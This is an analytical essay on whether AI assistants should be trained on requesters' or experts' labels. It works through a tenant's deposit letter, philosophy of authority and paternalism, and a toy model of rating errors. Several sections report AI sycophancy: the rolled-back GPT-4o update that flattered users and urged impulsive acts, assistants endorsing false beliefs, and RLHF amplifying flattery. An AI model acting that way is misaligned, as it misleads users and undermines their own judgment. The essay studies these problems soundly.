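Ratings also depend on what people have heard about a system before they use it. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people each work with one of six GPT or Claude models. Each person first read a page about their model. For a third of them the page was accurate, and for the rest it described a stronger or weaker model from the same family. They then used the model to recreate a picture, write a message applying for a sales job and invent funny acronyms.

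Before using the model, people who expected it to be stronger than it was gave its intelligence 5.46 out of 7, while those who expected it to be weaker gave it 4.79. Working with the model narrowed this gap but didn't close it. The description of the model had no detectable effect on the quality of their work, which depended on the model's actual ability.

The researchers also looked at why people's opinions of the model changed during the session. They used standardised coefficients. A coefficient of 0.5 means that people one standard deviation higher on a factor changed their opinion by half a standard deviation more.

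| Factor | Change in rated usefulness and ease of use | Change in rated intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the finished work | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Whether the model met expectations | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Gain in the user's own confidence | 0.47 | 0.36 |

Neither coefficient for quality differs significantly from zero, perhaps partly because quality is hard to measure here. An AI judge scored the work, and its scores correlated with human raters' scores at only about 0.30, about as well as the raters agreed with one another. Noise like that makes any real relationship look weaker. Still, the scores distinguished work done with stronger models from work done with weaker ones, and users' changes of opinion did not follow the scores.

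Expectations probably distort some labels much more than others. If the tenant chooses between two letters from the same assistant, the assistant's reputation helps both equally, so it shouldn't affect her choice. It could affect whether she gives a single letter a thumbs-up, or which of two assistants she prefers if she knows their names. Morabito and colleagues recommend hiding the model's identity or measuring what users expect.

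People may also be less inclined to change an assistant's answers when it has a good reputation. On the acronym task, participants who thought they had a stronger model submitted text closer to the model's own wording than those who thought they had a weaker one. Average similarity was 0.32 for the first group and 0.17 for the second, on a scale where 1 means identical. A funny acronym is very different from a legal letter, but a tenant who believes the assistant knows the law also has less reason to ask anyone about deadlines.

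### Pleasure now, regret later

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of harm in 1.5 million conversations with Claude. An AI classifier flagged conversations that could lead a user to believe something false, to hand over a moral judgment to Claude, or to act against her own values. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

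In a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, users approved of the flagged conversations more often than average. The same was true when there were signs that they had adopted a false belief. But approval was well below average when there were signs that they had acted against their values. Some of these users had sent an ex or a relative a message the assistant wrote, and came back to say things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

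People may approve of bad advice until they discover the damage. The experiment with hindsight labels is much better evidence for this than the conversation ratings are, because the same people rated the same shopping advice twice, and their ratings of bad advice fell once they saw the outcome. In the conversations, the classifier found regret partly by looking for regretful remarks, so low ratings are no surprise. Similarly, it recognised new false beliefs partly from remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which people make when they are pleased.

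Sharma and colleagues also point out that they don't know how users would have rated a different answer. Someone who gave a thumbs-up to enthusiastic support for a conspiracy theory might have rated a tactful, sceptical reply just as highly. People who discuss such theories with an assistant may simply be generous raters.

Another difficulty is that the classifier is itself an outside judge. Sharma and colleagues hold that people have to discover their own values, but the classifier is an AI model that must judge from one conversation whether a user is acting on hers. A man who asks for the exact words of a text message to his girlfriend may be handing over something he would rather have kept, or he may just be bad at writing. The researchers say the high ratings could reflect a real and lasting wish to defer to the assistant.

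They also checked whether a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers would encourage this behaviour. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit it from an assistant, generated 32 answers to each, and had the reward model pick the best. The share of harmful choices changed little when the reward model had more answers to pick from. Users' raw approval therefore seems a worse guide than a reward model trained on broader criteria, though the reward model also did little to discourage the behaviour.

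### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI had to roll back an update to GPT-4o within days of finishing its release in ChatGPT on 25 April. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the update made the model flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

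Before the launch, OpenAI let a small number of users try the new model and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of users on the old one. The users seemed to like the new model. Some of the company's expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the users' positive response. It later called this the wrong decision.

The trial was a poor safeguard because it relied on the same kind of evidence as the training. If users' ratings reward flattery, a model trained on them will flatter and then do well in a test based on users' ratings. The testers' advantage was that their errors had a different source, and it had little to do with knowing users' goals.

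The evidence against the users is mixed, however. OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, and offers only an early assessment of the cause. Its experts worried mainly about tone and style, and did not explicitly identify the problem as sycophancy. The company's automated tests of the model's behaviour also looked good. After the launch, feedback from users helped OpenAI recognise the problem within two days.

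OpenAI still finds users' ratings valuable, partly because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. This fits Chi and colleagues' finding that lay raters overlooked endorsement much more often than they saw it where there was none. A user who approves of an answer may just have failed to notice a fault.

### Options nobody offered

The tenant's label can't show that a polite formal demand would serve her better than either letter A or letter B, however carefully she reads them. In the formula that trains the reward model, the probability of choosing A depends only on the difference between the two letters' scores, so adding ten points to both doesn't change it. Her label can therefore be the same whether both letters are excellent or both would lose her the deposit.

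A thumbs-up on a single letter isn't much better. It indicates that the letter met the tenant's expectations, but she can't expect an option she has never heard of.

Prakash and colleagues found many gaps of this kind in the advice on abuse. None of the four chatbots mentioned that spyware can survive a factory reset if someone has removed the phone's built-in restrictions, an omission the researchers counted 49 times. Even if a survivor had ranked all four answers to her question, her ranking could not have revealed the missing fact. The chatbots also often failed to mention a service that creates digital fingerprints of intimate images so that participating websites can remove copies.

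An expert who can only rank the answers can't report what is missing from them either. If the lawyer picks letter B, the developer learns no more about the polite demand than from the tenant's choice. But the lawyer knows that such a letter is possible and could write it if the developer asked. The researchers found the gaps in the abuse advice by writing down what each answer lacked, which they couldn't have recorded in a ranking.

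Labels from other requests can sometimes help. If another tenant chooses a polite formal demand, the reward model may learn to score such letters highly, and the assistant may then offer one to the next person. But some model has to write the letter before anyone can choose it, so if every model leaves out the same fact, collecting more rankings of their answers won't reveal it.

### When being understood is the goal

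Some apparent errors may reflect goals that the researchers didn't count. In one experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people described a personal problem and discussed it briefly with three unlabelled AI systems, one that agreed with them, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. When the researchers asked which one they would most want to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the one that agreed.

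People who chose the system that agreed with them were especially likely to say that it understood them best. They also found it easier to talk to than people who chose the challenging system found theirs. But they were no more likely than anyone else to say that their choice gave the most useful advice, so there is little sign that they mistook agreement for good advice. Someone who comes home from an awful day at work may want to feel understood, and she is the authority on whether she wants that and whether she got it. An outside judge would be wrong to mark the reply down for containing no useful advice.

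It's less clear that people come to an assistant with this goal. In another experiment by the same researchers, people considered emotional support and validation much less important when they imagined talking to an AI than to someone close to them. They may discover that they like the agreement only once they get it. The wish is still real, but a preference that appears mid-conversation could reflect what the assistant happened to offer as much as what the person came for.

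Sycophancy may also have a drawback that users can't see at the time. Ibrahim and colleagues had people discuss personal problems with an AI system over three weeks. Those who used a sycophantic system consistently found the conversations more helpful than those who used a neutral one, but they were slightly less satisfied with their social lives offline (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7). They didn't spend less time with other people, and their emotional well-being was no worse. The researchers chose topics on which the user might be about to do something unwise, such as ending a friendship, so the difference could be smaller in ordinary use.

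If someone knew about this small loss of satisfaction elsewhere and still chose the agreeable assistant, it would be hard to call her choice an error, because the assistant may be worth the loss to her. But the 500 people in the choice experiment had exchanged only a few messages with each system, and nobody had told them about the loss.

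## Whether knowing better gives a right to overrule

The last premise in the argument for the requester is that whoever judges best should decide. It implies that a lawyer who knew about the reference and was still right to prefer letter B should overrule the tenant.

### The expert and the boss

In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2007) calls the inference from knowing better to having authority the expert/boss fallacy, and he replies to it, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He defines authority as the moral power to require or forbid other people's actions by commanding them. He grants that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better than others what should be done, but he denies that their knowledge gives them authority over everyone else.

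Medicine is his simplest example. It makes sense to defer to a doctor, but the doctor's right to perform a procedure comes mainly from the patient's consent, not from expertise. Similarly, the lawyer may send letter B if the tenant hires him to handle the deposit, but not if she only asks for his opinion, even if that opinion is excellent.

Most citizens never consented to their government, so Estlund also needs an argument that doesn't depend on consent. He asks the reader to imagine that one religion is true. If expertise brought authority, that religion's followers would have a right to rule people who sincerely doubt that they know anything special. Estlund thinks this doubt keeps their expertise from giving them authority. But he gives no weight to some objections, such as those from people who believe their race should rule others. The tenant could reasonably deny that a housing lawyer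 is an expert on how much her reference is worth, though she could hardly deny that he knows more than she does about deadlines.

In Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), Estlund explained that his question was not rhetorical and that some bosses are legitimate. The economist Bryan Caplan objected in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best" is a better reason than "because there are more of us". That is a fair challenge to a defender of majority rule, but the tenant isn't appealing to a majority and can say instead that her own deposit and next flat are at stake.

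She needs a reason like this because Estlund's objection applies to her as well as to the lawyer. Knowing her own goals best doesn't give her a right to decide, just as his expertise doesn't give him one. If she has that right, it is because the letter is hers to send, and she would keep it even if her sister knew her goals better than she did.

The premise is therefore false as a claim about rights, but a weaker claim about whom to believe still holds. A developer who wants to know which letter usually serves tenants better should believe whoever is most likely to be right. Relying on the lawyer's label doesn't give the lawyer authority over anyone, because nobody has to obey a label.

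### When following someone else is the better way to act

Joseph Raz, probably the most influential recent philosopher of authority, gives knowledge a larger role. He thinks authority is legitimate when it serves the people subject to it. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, sets out the conditions. Under the central one, the normal justification thesis, the lawyer can have authority over the tenant only if she would act better on the reasons she already has by following his directives.

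Authority in this sense is stronger than good advice. If the lawyer advises the tenant to send letter B, she weighs his advice with her other reasons. If he has authority, his directive also gives her a reason not to act on her own reasons for sending letter A.

The lawyer easily meets the central condition on the deadline, because the tenant wants her money and would miss the deadline without him. Whether he meets it on the choice between letters depends on what she would do otherwise. Suppose 100 tenants make the same request. Letter B would be better for 80 of them, and letter A for the 20 who depend on a reference. None knows about the deadline, and they all choose A because it is friendlier, so only 20 send the better letter. If they all followed the lawyer's advice to send B, 80 would send the better letter.

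But the lawyer could also tell them about the deadline. If 90 of them then chose the right letter, they would do better by using his information than by obeying him. On these invented figures, Raz's condition favours obeying the lawyer only while he keeps the deadline to himself. If learning about the deadline confused people and only 70 chose well, the condition would favour obeying him even after he had told them. So the case for deferring to an expert is strongest when he can't easily pass on what he knows, as with a surgeon's feel for which operations go wrong.

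Raz also requires that an authority's directives come from its own attempt to weigh the reasons that apply to the person. A lawyer who has never heard of the reference can't do this properly. An annotator who picks the threatening letter because he enjoys a fight isn't trying to, so he would fail this condition even if that letter happened to be the better one.

Acting well on the matter must also count for more than deciding it for oneself, which Kirby calls the independence condition. Raz values autonomy partly because people help to create what is valuable in their own lives through the projects and relationships they commit to. If the tenant asks whether to forgive her father, a wise counsellor might predict better than she can which decision she would be happy with, but it could still matter more that she makes the decision. By contrast, most tenants would happily let somebody else choose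 the wording of a formal demand if that got the money back.

The deposit letter has parts of both kinds. The tenant loses little by deferring to the lawyer on how to make a valid demand, but she has more reason to decide for herself whether to risk falling out with the landlord. Raz's conditions therefore give the lawyer limited authority at most, and his overall preference for B doesn't show which part of his verdict falls within that authority.

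### Authority that the tenant has never heard of

Raz (2006) adds in *The Problem of Authority* that people must be able to know who has legitimate authority over them. Without reliable beliefs about this, they would follow the right authority only by luck. The tenant can check the lawyer's qualifications but not those of an anonymous annotator whose labels shaped her assistant two years ago, and she may not know that such people exist.

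Kirby argues that Raz can't consistently keep this requirement. Raz needs it to say that people who obey an authority still rely on their own judgment, because they have judged for themselves that the authority deserves obedience. But he also defends governments that promote what is truly good for citizens, including citizens who are wrong about what that is. Kirby thinks Raz can defend such governments only if authority doesn't depend on what its subjects believe.

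The version that includes the requirement seems to fit labels better. The normal justification thesis concerns a person who intends to be guided by somebody's directives. A tenant who gets a letter from an assistant trained on a lawyer's labels has no such intention. She may well be better off for the letter, but she hasn't deferred to the lawyer, just as a driver doesn't defer to the engineers who tuned her brakes.

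Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, rejects Raz's thesis on more basic grounds. He argues that the fact that we would benefit from following someone's directives is the wrong kind of reason to give them authority. Suppose the tenant hears the lawyer's advice, ignores it and loses her deposit. She may have been foolish, but it is hard to see how she has wronged the lawyer or why she would owe him an explanation. If authority involves being answerable to someone, Raz has explained only when it is wise to take advice.

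We can decide what to do with the labels without settling this dispute. On Darwall's view, the lawyer's knowledge gives him no authority. Raz's theory is more generous, but even it gives him authority only where the tenant does better by following him than by being told what he knows, and where she has no strong reason to choose for herself.

### Goods that buyers judge badly

One can argue for outside judges without claiming that they have authority over anyone. In *The Principles of Political Economy*, Mill separates two kinds of government intervention. A government can command people and punish those who disobey, which Mill thinks needs a very strong justification. It can also give advice, publish information or set up its own service alongside private ones. Mill finds this second kind much easier to defend because it leaves people free to do something else.

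Mill's general rule is to leave people alone, for much the same reasons as he gives in *On Liberty*. But he doubts that buyers can always judge what they buy. They are usually the best judges of material things that satisfy a want or a taste, since nobody can overrule the person who feels the want. They can also be presumed to be good judges of the tools they use in their regular work. This applies to a programmer who asks for a script of a kind she writes every week, but not to the tenant, who may demand a deposit back only two or three times in her life.

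Education is Mill's main exception. He writes that "the uncultivated cannot be competent judges of cultivation", and that people who most need to become wiser usually want it least. Market demand is therefore a poor test of teaching. The nearest case for an AI assistant is a learner who asks for help with French. She may prefer a tutor who corrects every sentence for her over one who makes her find the mistakes herself, and she may not be able to tell which has taught her more until she has to use French without help.

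The tenant knows what she wants and lacks a fact about how to get it. Mill's ignorant student may not yet value what education would give him, so telling him a fact wouldn't necessarily change his choice. An outside judge who favours the demanding tutor for such a student therefore comes closer to replacing his goals than the lawyer does to replacing the tenant's. The French learner is in between, because she did ask to learn French.

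Mill limits even this exception. He would let the state require parents to have their children taught, but not monopolize teaching or compel or bribe anyone to use its teachers. He thinks state teachers, though they may well be better than the average private teacher, won't know everything that all teachers know between them. He also distinguishes help that weakens people from "help towards doing without help". By that test, a developer has a better case for rewarding an explanation of the deadline than for rewarding a letter that silently takes account of it.

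Two more of Mill's exceptions are relevant to assistants. Some people, such as young children, can't judge their own interests, though Mill objects strongly to laws that put women in the same class. And people who bind themselves for life, as in marriage, often decide before they have any experience of what they are agreeing to. Mill trusts a person's judgment most when it rests on present, personal experience and she can reverse it. He had long contracts in mind, but by the same reasoning, a label on a resignation letter should get somewhat less weight than one on a dinner recipe, because the cook can try another recipe tomorrow.

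People who have good decisions made for them also lose practice in judging for themselves. Mill thinks people develop judgment by managing their own affairs, and that those who expect to have everything done for them remain only half developed. If a developer relied on expert labels for every kind of request, its system might write better letters for tenants, but over time the tenants might become less able to tell a good letter from a bad one.

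### Soft and hard paternalism

Paternalism means interfering with a person's choices for her own good without her consent. Philosophers call it soft when her choice isn't properly voluntary, for instance because she is mistaken about what she is doing, and hard when she has chosen freely and knows the relevant facts.

In *On Liberty*, Mill argues that an official may pull back a man who is about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, because the man wants to cross the river and doesn't want to fall into it. If the man knew the bridge was unsafe and wanted to take the risk, Mill would let the official warn him but not hold him back.

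The lawyer who prefers B because the tenant doesn't know about the deadline is in roughly the official's position. If the tenant has heard about the deadline, believes it, and still wants A because the flat matters more to her, overruling her for her own good would be hard paternalism. The briefed label shows whether a developer who overrules her would be practising soft or hard paternalism. Soft paternalism is also harder to excuse when there is time to brief her, just as the official has no reason to grab a man he could have called out to.

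It is less clear that training on the lawyer's label interferes with the tenant. She can still ask the assistant for a friendlier letter, write one herself or use another assistant. In Mill's terms, the developer resembles a government that runs a good school and lets people go elsewhere. The developer also has to train on something, so the lawyer's label doesn't deprive her of a neutral assistant she could otherwise have had. And if the lawyer picks B because he thinks informed tenants would pick it, he is trying to predict their wishes rather than replace them.

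But the tenant can choose only among the letters she sees or thinks to ask for. If training makes the friendly letter rare, it removes an option for most users without their knowledge. They can't disregard a label they have never heard of, as they could a warning they received. Mill's tolerance for state schools also depends on there being other schools. If a few companies train the assistants that nearly everyone uses, and they all prefer the same experts, a user who switches to another assistant may get the same letter.

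Whether a label is paternalistic depends largely on the request it is attached to. Suppose the tenant asks only for a letter to get her deposit back. A label in favour of B teaches the assistant what to offer when it has no other information about her, and she can still reject the offer. Now suppose she writes, "I know I'll lose the claim if I don't demand the money this month, but please keep it friendly and don't demand anything." If a judge still prefers B because he thinks she ought to stand up for herself, he is teaching the assistant to disregard an informed choice. That is paternalistic in any ordinary sense, even though she could still write the letter herself.

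An outside judge's label is paternalistic when he puts his goals in place of those of the person asking, not merely because he is an outsider. The wrong is more serious when an assistant trained on such labels won't do what she asks even after she has shown that she understands the risk. Since a label doesn't include the judge's reasons, it may not show whose goals he had in mind.

### Three roles for an annotator

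Coyne helps to separate these cases by asking what an annotator's judgment is for. An annotator may extend the designers' judgment to cases they have no time to consider, supply evidence about something, or hold authority to decide how the system should behave. Applied to the deposit letters, the roles would work like this:

| Role | What the annotator should ask | What designers should do if they disagree |
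|---|---|---|
| Extension | Which letter would the company want the assistant to write? | Overrule the annotator |
| Evidence | Which letter is more likely to serve this tenant? | Treat the label as a reason to reconsider |
| Authority | Which kind of letter should the assistant write? | Follow the label, within reasonable limits |

Coyne finds published examples of labellers serving as extensions of the designers, as sources of evidence, and as authorities. The InstructGPT researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they chose labellers partly by how well they agreed with the researchers' own rankings, which makes those labellers extensions of the designers. He reads Anthropic's early experiment as treating labels as evidence, because the company let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. His example of authority is jury learning,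 in which a developer decides which groups' views should determine a system's verdict, and in what proportions.

Developers can defeat their own purpose by mixing the roles, as when they recruit annotators as representatives of the public and then drop those who disagree with the designers. Evidence and authority can go together, however, as in the example of a jury, which Coyne borrows from Estlund. Estlund thinks a verdict binds people even when it is mistaken, partly because trials tend to find the truth. Nobody would think a jailer should obey a coin toss, even though it would be equally fair to both sides.

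Coyne thinks that being an annotator does not in itself give someone authority. A group of annotators can acquire it, and act as a kind of small legislature, if they are a random or representative sample of the population and the designers agree to be bound by their decisions. He also warns that extension risks elitism and paternalism, because it leaves decisions to a few designers.

The roles matter for responsibility too. A company could keep most of the control over its assistant but claim that users or experts had decided how it behaves, and so appear less responsible for any harm. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI instead accepted that the launch had been its own mistake.

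### What the requester has authority over

The tenant represents only herself, so she doesn't have the kind of authority Coyne has. But she will sign the letter and live with the result, which gives her a claim that his annotators lack. That claim gives her authority over her own answer, so she can decide whether to send it, how friendly it should sound and how much of her own money to risk. This right to decide gives others reason to do as she asks, while her first-person authority over what she wants only gives them reason to believe her.

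Coyne gives designers considerable say over style, partly because a company has an interest in how its assistant talks to people. That is reasonable for the assistant's own voice, but much less convincing for a letter the tenant sends under her own name, since its tone is surely hers to choose.

The tenant's authority doesn't extend to the answers other people receive. If the developer uses her label only to adjust her own future answers, that use stays within her authority. But if the developer uses it to train a model for everyone, it affects tenants who never chose her to speak for them. For those tenants, her label can only be evidence of what people in a similar position might want.

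Collecting more requesters' labels doesn't completely solve this. Users who volunteer ratings are not a random sample. Only a tiny share of Meta's users leave hearts, for example. A developer could draw a random sample of requesters and agree to follow their majority, which might satisfy Coyne's conditions. Suppose 70 out of 100 tenants want a friendly letter and 30 want a stern one. The majority can reasonably settle what the assistant offers first, but the other 30 still have the right to decide about their own letters, because that right doesn't depend on being in the majority. The assistant should still write them a stern letter when they ask.

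### Harm to other people

If letter B threatens to publish a false accusation against the landlord, the tenant's preference for it doesn't give her authority over his reputation. Mill leaves each person in charge of the part of her life that doesn't affect other people's interests. When her actions do affect others, he still expects anyone who wants to restrict her to justify it, and says that a merely presumed injury isn't enough. So the tenant shouldn't be overruled just because her letter will annoy the landlord, but defamation is a reason to overrule her.

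An outside judge doesn't need to know a tenant's interests better than she does to mark down a letter that defames her landlord. Marking it down isn't paternalistic, because it protects the landlord. The same applies when someone asks how to read a partner's private messages. In both cases, the person asking may judge correctly which answer would work, but an answer that works would harm someone else, so her label shouldn't count in its favour.

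### What Anthropic and OpenAI say they want

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents describing how their assistants should behave. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude asks it to respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives, and to give weight to their long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests. When a legal activity endangers only the person asking, Claude should generally favour her autonomy. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec allowed the assistant to push back politely if a request ran against the user's long-term goals, but told it to respect her final decision.

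Both documents seem to recommend much the same thing for the tenant. The assistant should tell her about the deadline and write the friendly letter if she still wants it. A developer could train the assistant to do this with labels from either the lawyer or the tenant. The lawyer could reward answers that mention the deadline, and the tenant, once she knows about it, could reward answers that leave the choice to her.

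## When to use the requester's label and when an outside one

Whether to train on the tenant's label or the lawyer's depends on what makes one letter better than the other. The tenant can see most of the difference if it lies mainly in how well the letters suit her plans, while the lawyer can see most of it if it lies mainly in their legal effect. A small model with invented numbers makes this more precise and shows how a requester who starts out as the better judge can fall behind.

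### What each judge can see

Let g be how much better letter A fits the tenant's private goals than letter B does, and let q be how much better A is in ways that only an expert can see. Either number can be negative, and the true difference between the letters is g + q. Across many pairs of answers, g and q follow normal distributions (bell curves) centred on zero, and neither gives any clue to the other. The requester sees only g and picks the answer it favours. The expert does the same with q. The probability that a label picks the better answer is then

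1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

where r is the correlation between what the judge sees and g + q. A judge with a correlation of 0 might as well toss a coin, and a judge with a correlation of 1 is always right.

If g has a standard deviation (roughly, a typical size) of 1 and q has a standard deviation of 2, the requester is right 64.8% of the time and the expert 85.2%. If g has the larger standard deviation instead, 2 to q's 1, the requester is right 85.2% of the time and the expert 64.8%.

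The formula comes from geometry. If we plot each pair of answers as a point, with g across and q up, each measured in its own standard deviations, the points are equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre. The requester's verdict changes at the line where g is zero, but the correct verdict changes at the line where g + q is zero, so she is wrong about the points in the two wedges between the lines. When q is typically twice as large as g, the lines meet at about 63.4 degrees. The two wedges then cover 35.2% of all directions, so she is right 64.8% of the time.

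The two judges agree half the time, and they are always right when they agree, because g and q then favor the same answer. Even when the expert has the advantage, the requester is right in about three disagreements out of ten. A developer who always sides with the expert gets those wrong, and no rule for choosing between the two labels can be right more than 85.2% of the time. But either judge would always be right if they also knew what the other knows.

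In real answers, g and q often go together. For example, a letter that insults the landlord is bad both for the tenant's plans and legally. Most requesters can also see a little of q. The percentages therefore don't estimate how often real people are right, but the model is useful for working out whether a change in circumstances favors the requester or an outside judge.

### When flattery sways the requester

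Now take the case that favours the requester, with a deviation of 2 for g and 1 for q. Suppose she is also swayed by how much more one answer flatters her than the other. This has nothing to do with g or q, and it has a standard deviation of b. Her correlation with the truth becomes 4 / (√5 × √(4 + b²)), which gives these results:

| Deviation of flattery (b) | Requester right | Expert right |
|---|---|---|
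| 0 | 85.2% | 64.8% |
| 2 | 71.8% | 64.8% |
| 4 | 63.1% | 64.8% |

Once b passes about 3.5, the expert, who knows nothing about her goals, judges better than she does on requests where those goals matter most. That requires a lot of flattery, since it has to vary nearly twice as much from answer to answer as the fit with her goals does. The same arithmetic applies to an expert with irrelevant tastes of his own, such as a preference for threatening letters.

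Telling her the facts doesn't help much here. If b is 4 and she learns everything the expert knows, she is right 66.2% of the time, only three percentage points more than before. A briefing corrects ignorance but not the effect of flattery. To reduce that effect, the developer could rewrite both answers in the same tone before she compares them, or ask her a narrower question than which one she likes.

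### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

A developer trains on many labels, so how often one label is wrong matters less than whether the errors favour the same answers. Suppose letter B is better, but tenants read carelessly and each has only a 60% chance of picking it. A majority of 101 tenants will then pick B about 98% of the time. Now suppose letter A is so flattering that each tenant has only a 45% chance of picking B. A majority of 101 will pick B about 16% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 almost never will. Flattery causes errors that favour the same letter because everyone who compares the two letters reads the same flattery.

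Reward models remain fairly accurate when some of their training labels are randomly wrong. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found that randomly corrupting a quarter of the labels reduced a reward model's accuracy on a standard test from 84.3% to 80.4%, and corrupting half reduced it to 75.7%. Accuracy fell more on reasoning and difficult conversations than on safety, so careful labels probably help most on hard questions. Systematic errors in how people used the rating scale did almost no harm. A judge who rates every answer too generously still ranks them correctly, so a shared error does much damage only if it favours one kind of answer.

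Gains also shrink as labels accumulate. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller ones on its preferences. It found that the improvement from training grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, provided the developer lets the assistant move far enough from its starting point. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million would then increase the improvement by only about 40%. The same pattern held with noisy labels, but the judge in these experiments was right by definition, so a shared bias couldn't appear. A developer who already has a million requesters' labels would probably gain more from a few thousand labels of another kind than from another million of the same kind.

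Human labelling errors are not purely random. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that people disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts, and that reward models tend to memorise the resulting errors. Outside judges can also share a bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions might push many annotators' preferences in the same direction, and that averaging would not remove this shift even if each annotator worked alone. They offer this as a hypothesis to test and have not measured the shift.

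Training can also enlarge a shared bias. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version of the final stage, in which each answer's probability is multiplied by e^(strength × score). The strength is how hard the developer pushes the assistant towards high scores. Suppose 55% of requesters prefer a flattering answer to an equally good plain one, which gives flattering answers a lead of about 0.2 points. If half of the assistant's answers flattered the user before training, the share afterwards would be:

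| Strength of training | Share of flattering answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 10 | 88% |

So a slight lean in the labels can become a strong habit in the assistant.

Shapira and colleagues checked whether publicly available reward models have such gaps. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief, sometimes as tentatively as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with the reward models. Agreement scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. They also tried generating several answers and keeping the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, agreement became more common on those prompts and less common on the others. Optimizing more strongly for high scores therefore strengthens whichever tendency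 the reward model has, including a tendency to correct people.

Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that an assistant becomes more sycophantic if the person who writes the prompt labels the answers. People prefer answers that match their beliefs, and whoever wrote a mistaken prompt is certain to hold the mistaken belief. The conjecture would answer the question that Lambert credits to John Schulman, but Shapira and colleagues have not tested it. They accept that an outside judge may also favour an agreeable answer because it seems kinder. Their own remedy is to subtract points when an answer agrees with a false belief. This requires a reliable way to detect agreement, and they admit that soft endorsement is hard to tell from neutrality.

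### One person's context in everyone's labels

Requesters' labels lose some of their value in training even when every requester judges perfectly, because the reward model's data doesn't include the reasons for their choices, for example that one tenant chose the friendly letter to get a reference. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such information hidden context, meaning anything that affects a label but isn't given to the reward model, including who the labeller was and what instructions he followed.

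The small model illustrates the loss. In the case that favours requesters, g has a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 4. Suppose 1 of that 4 comes from goals shared by everyone who types the same prompt, and 3 from each person's private goals. A reward model trained on requesters' labels can learn at most the shared part. If it learned all of that part, it would pick the better answer for the next requester 64.8% of the time, even though each requester judged her own pair correctly 85.2% of the time. A reward model trained on experts' labels would also score 64.8%, and one that combined both sources properly would score 71.8%. The split between shared and private goals is invented, but a label will be more useful to the person who gave it than to the next requester whenever their goals differ.

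The part that requesters share is still valuable and hard to get from anyone else. An annotator might assume that tenants in a dispute want to fight, and so might a lawyer, who has met only tenants whose disputes got bad enough to need one. The labels of a thousand tenants could show that most would rather stay on good terms with their landlords.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when labels conflict, the standard method, given unlimited data, ranks answers by how often each would win against another answer picked at random, a voting rule called the Borda count. They give the example of a college-advice chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. If each of 80% of users loses 1 point of benefit when the chatbot mentions the grant, and each of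 the other 20% gains 10 points, the average user gains 1.2 points, but four out of five labels go against mentioning it.

This doesn't always happen. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the ranking matches the average benefit if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, independently. The grant breaks this condition because it matters enormously to a few people. A threat to go to court is similar, since it may do most tenants no harm but lose a few of them their next flat. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. A comparison does not record how much the choice matters, so a developer who wants to know that has to ask people directly.

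Later papers examine other consequences of the Borda count. According to *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026), the pooled ranking is safe for pairs that everyone ranks the same way whatever their context. *AllotNet* (2026), which concerns decisions about humanitarian aid, warns that the rule can give first place to an option that harms a minority, and that the order of two options can depend on which others are available. Letter A might therefore outscore letter B only because of the other letters that tenants happened to compare with them. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) adds that the effect on the assistant depends on how often it would have written each answer before this training.

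Some remedies score the same answer differently for different people. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a method that learns a few basic patterns of preference from many people and represents each person as a mixture of them. The system can then estimate a new user's mixture from only a few comparisons. This should work well for lasting tastes, such as a liking for short answers. It wouldn't reveal that she needs a reference from her landlord, because that need is specific to one tenancy and didn't affect her earlier choices.

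The simplest remedy is often to put the fact in the prompt. If the assistant asks the tenant whether she needs anything else from her landlord, her reply becomes part of the reward model's input. Developers can also ask requesters to state their goals when they label, then store those statements with the prompts. The tenant's label can then train the assistant to write for tenants who need a reference, without changing what it writes for everyone else.

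### Asking each judge a different question

A single label forces each judge to give a verdict on things he or she can't see. A developer could instead ask the requester about fit, tone and usefulness, and the expert about accuracy, risk and omissions. For the deposit letters, the questions and answers might look like this:

| Question | Whom to ask | Letter A | Letter B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it suit your plans? | Tenant | Yes, it keeps the landlord friendly | No, it would cost me the reference |
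| Would you be happy to sign it? | Tenant | Yes | No |
| Is it legally effective? | Lawyer | No, it misses the deadline | Yes |
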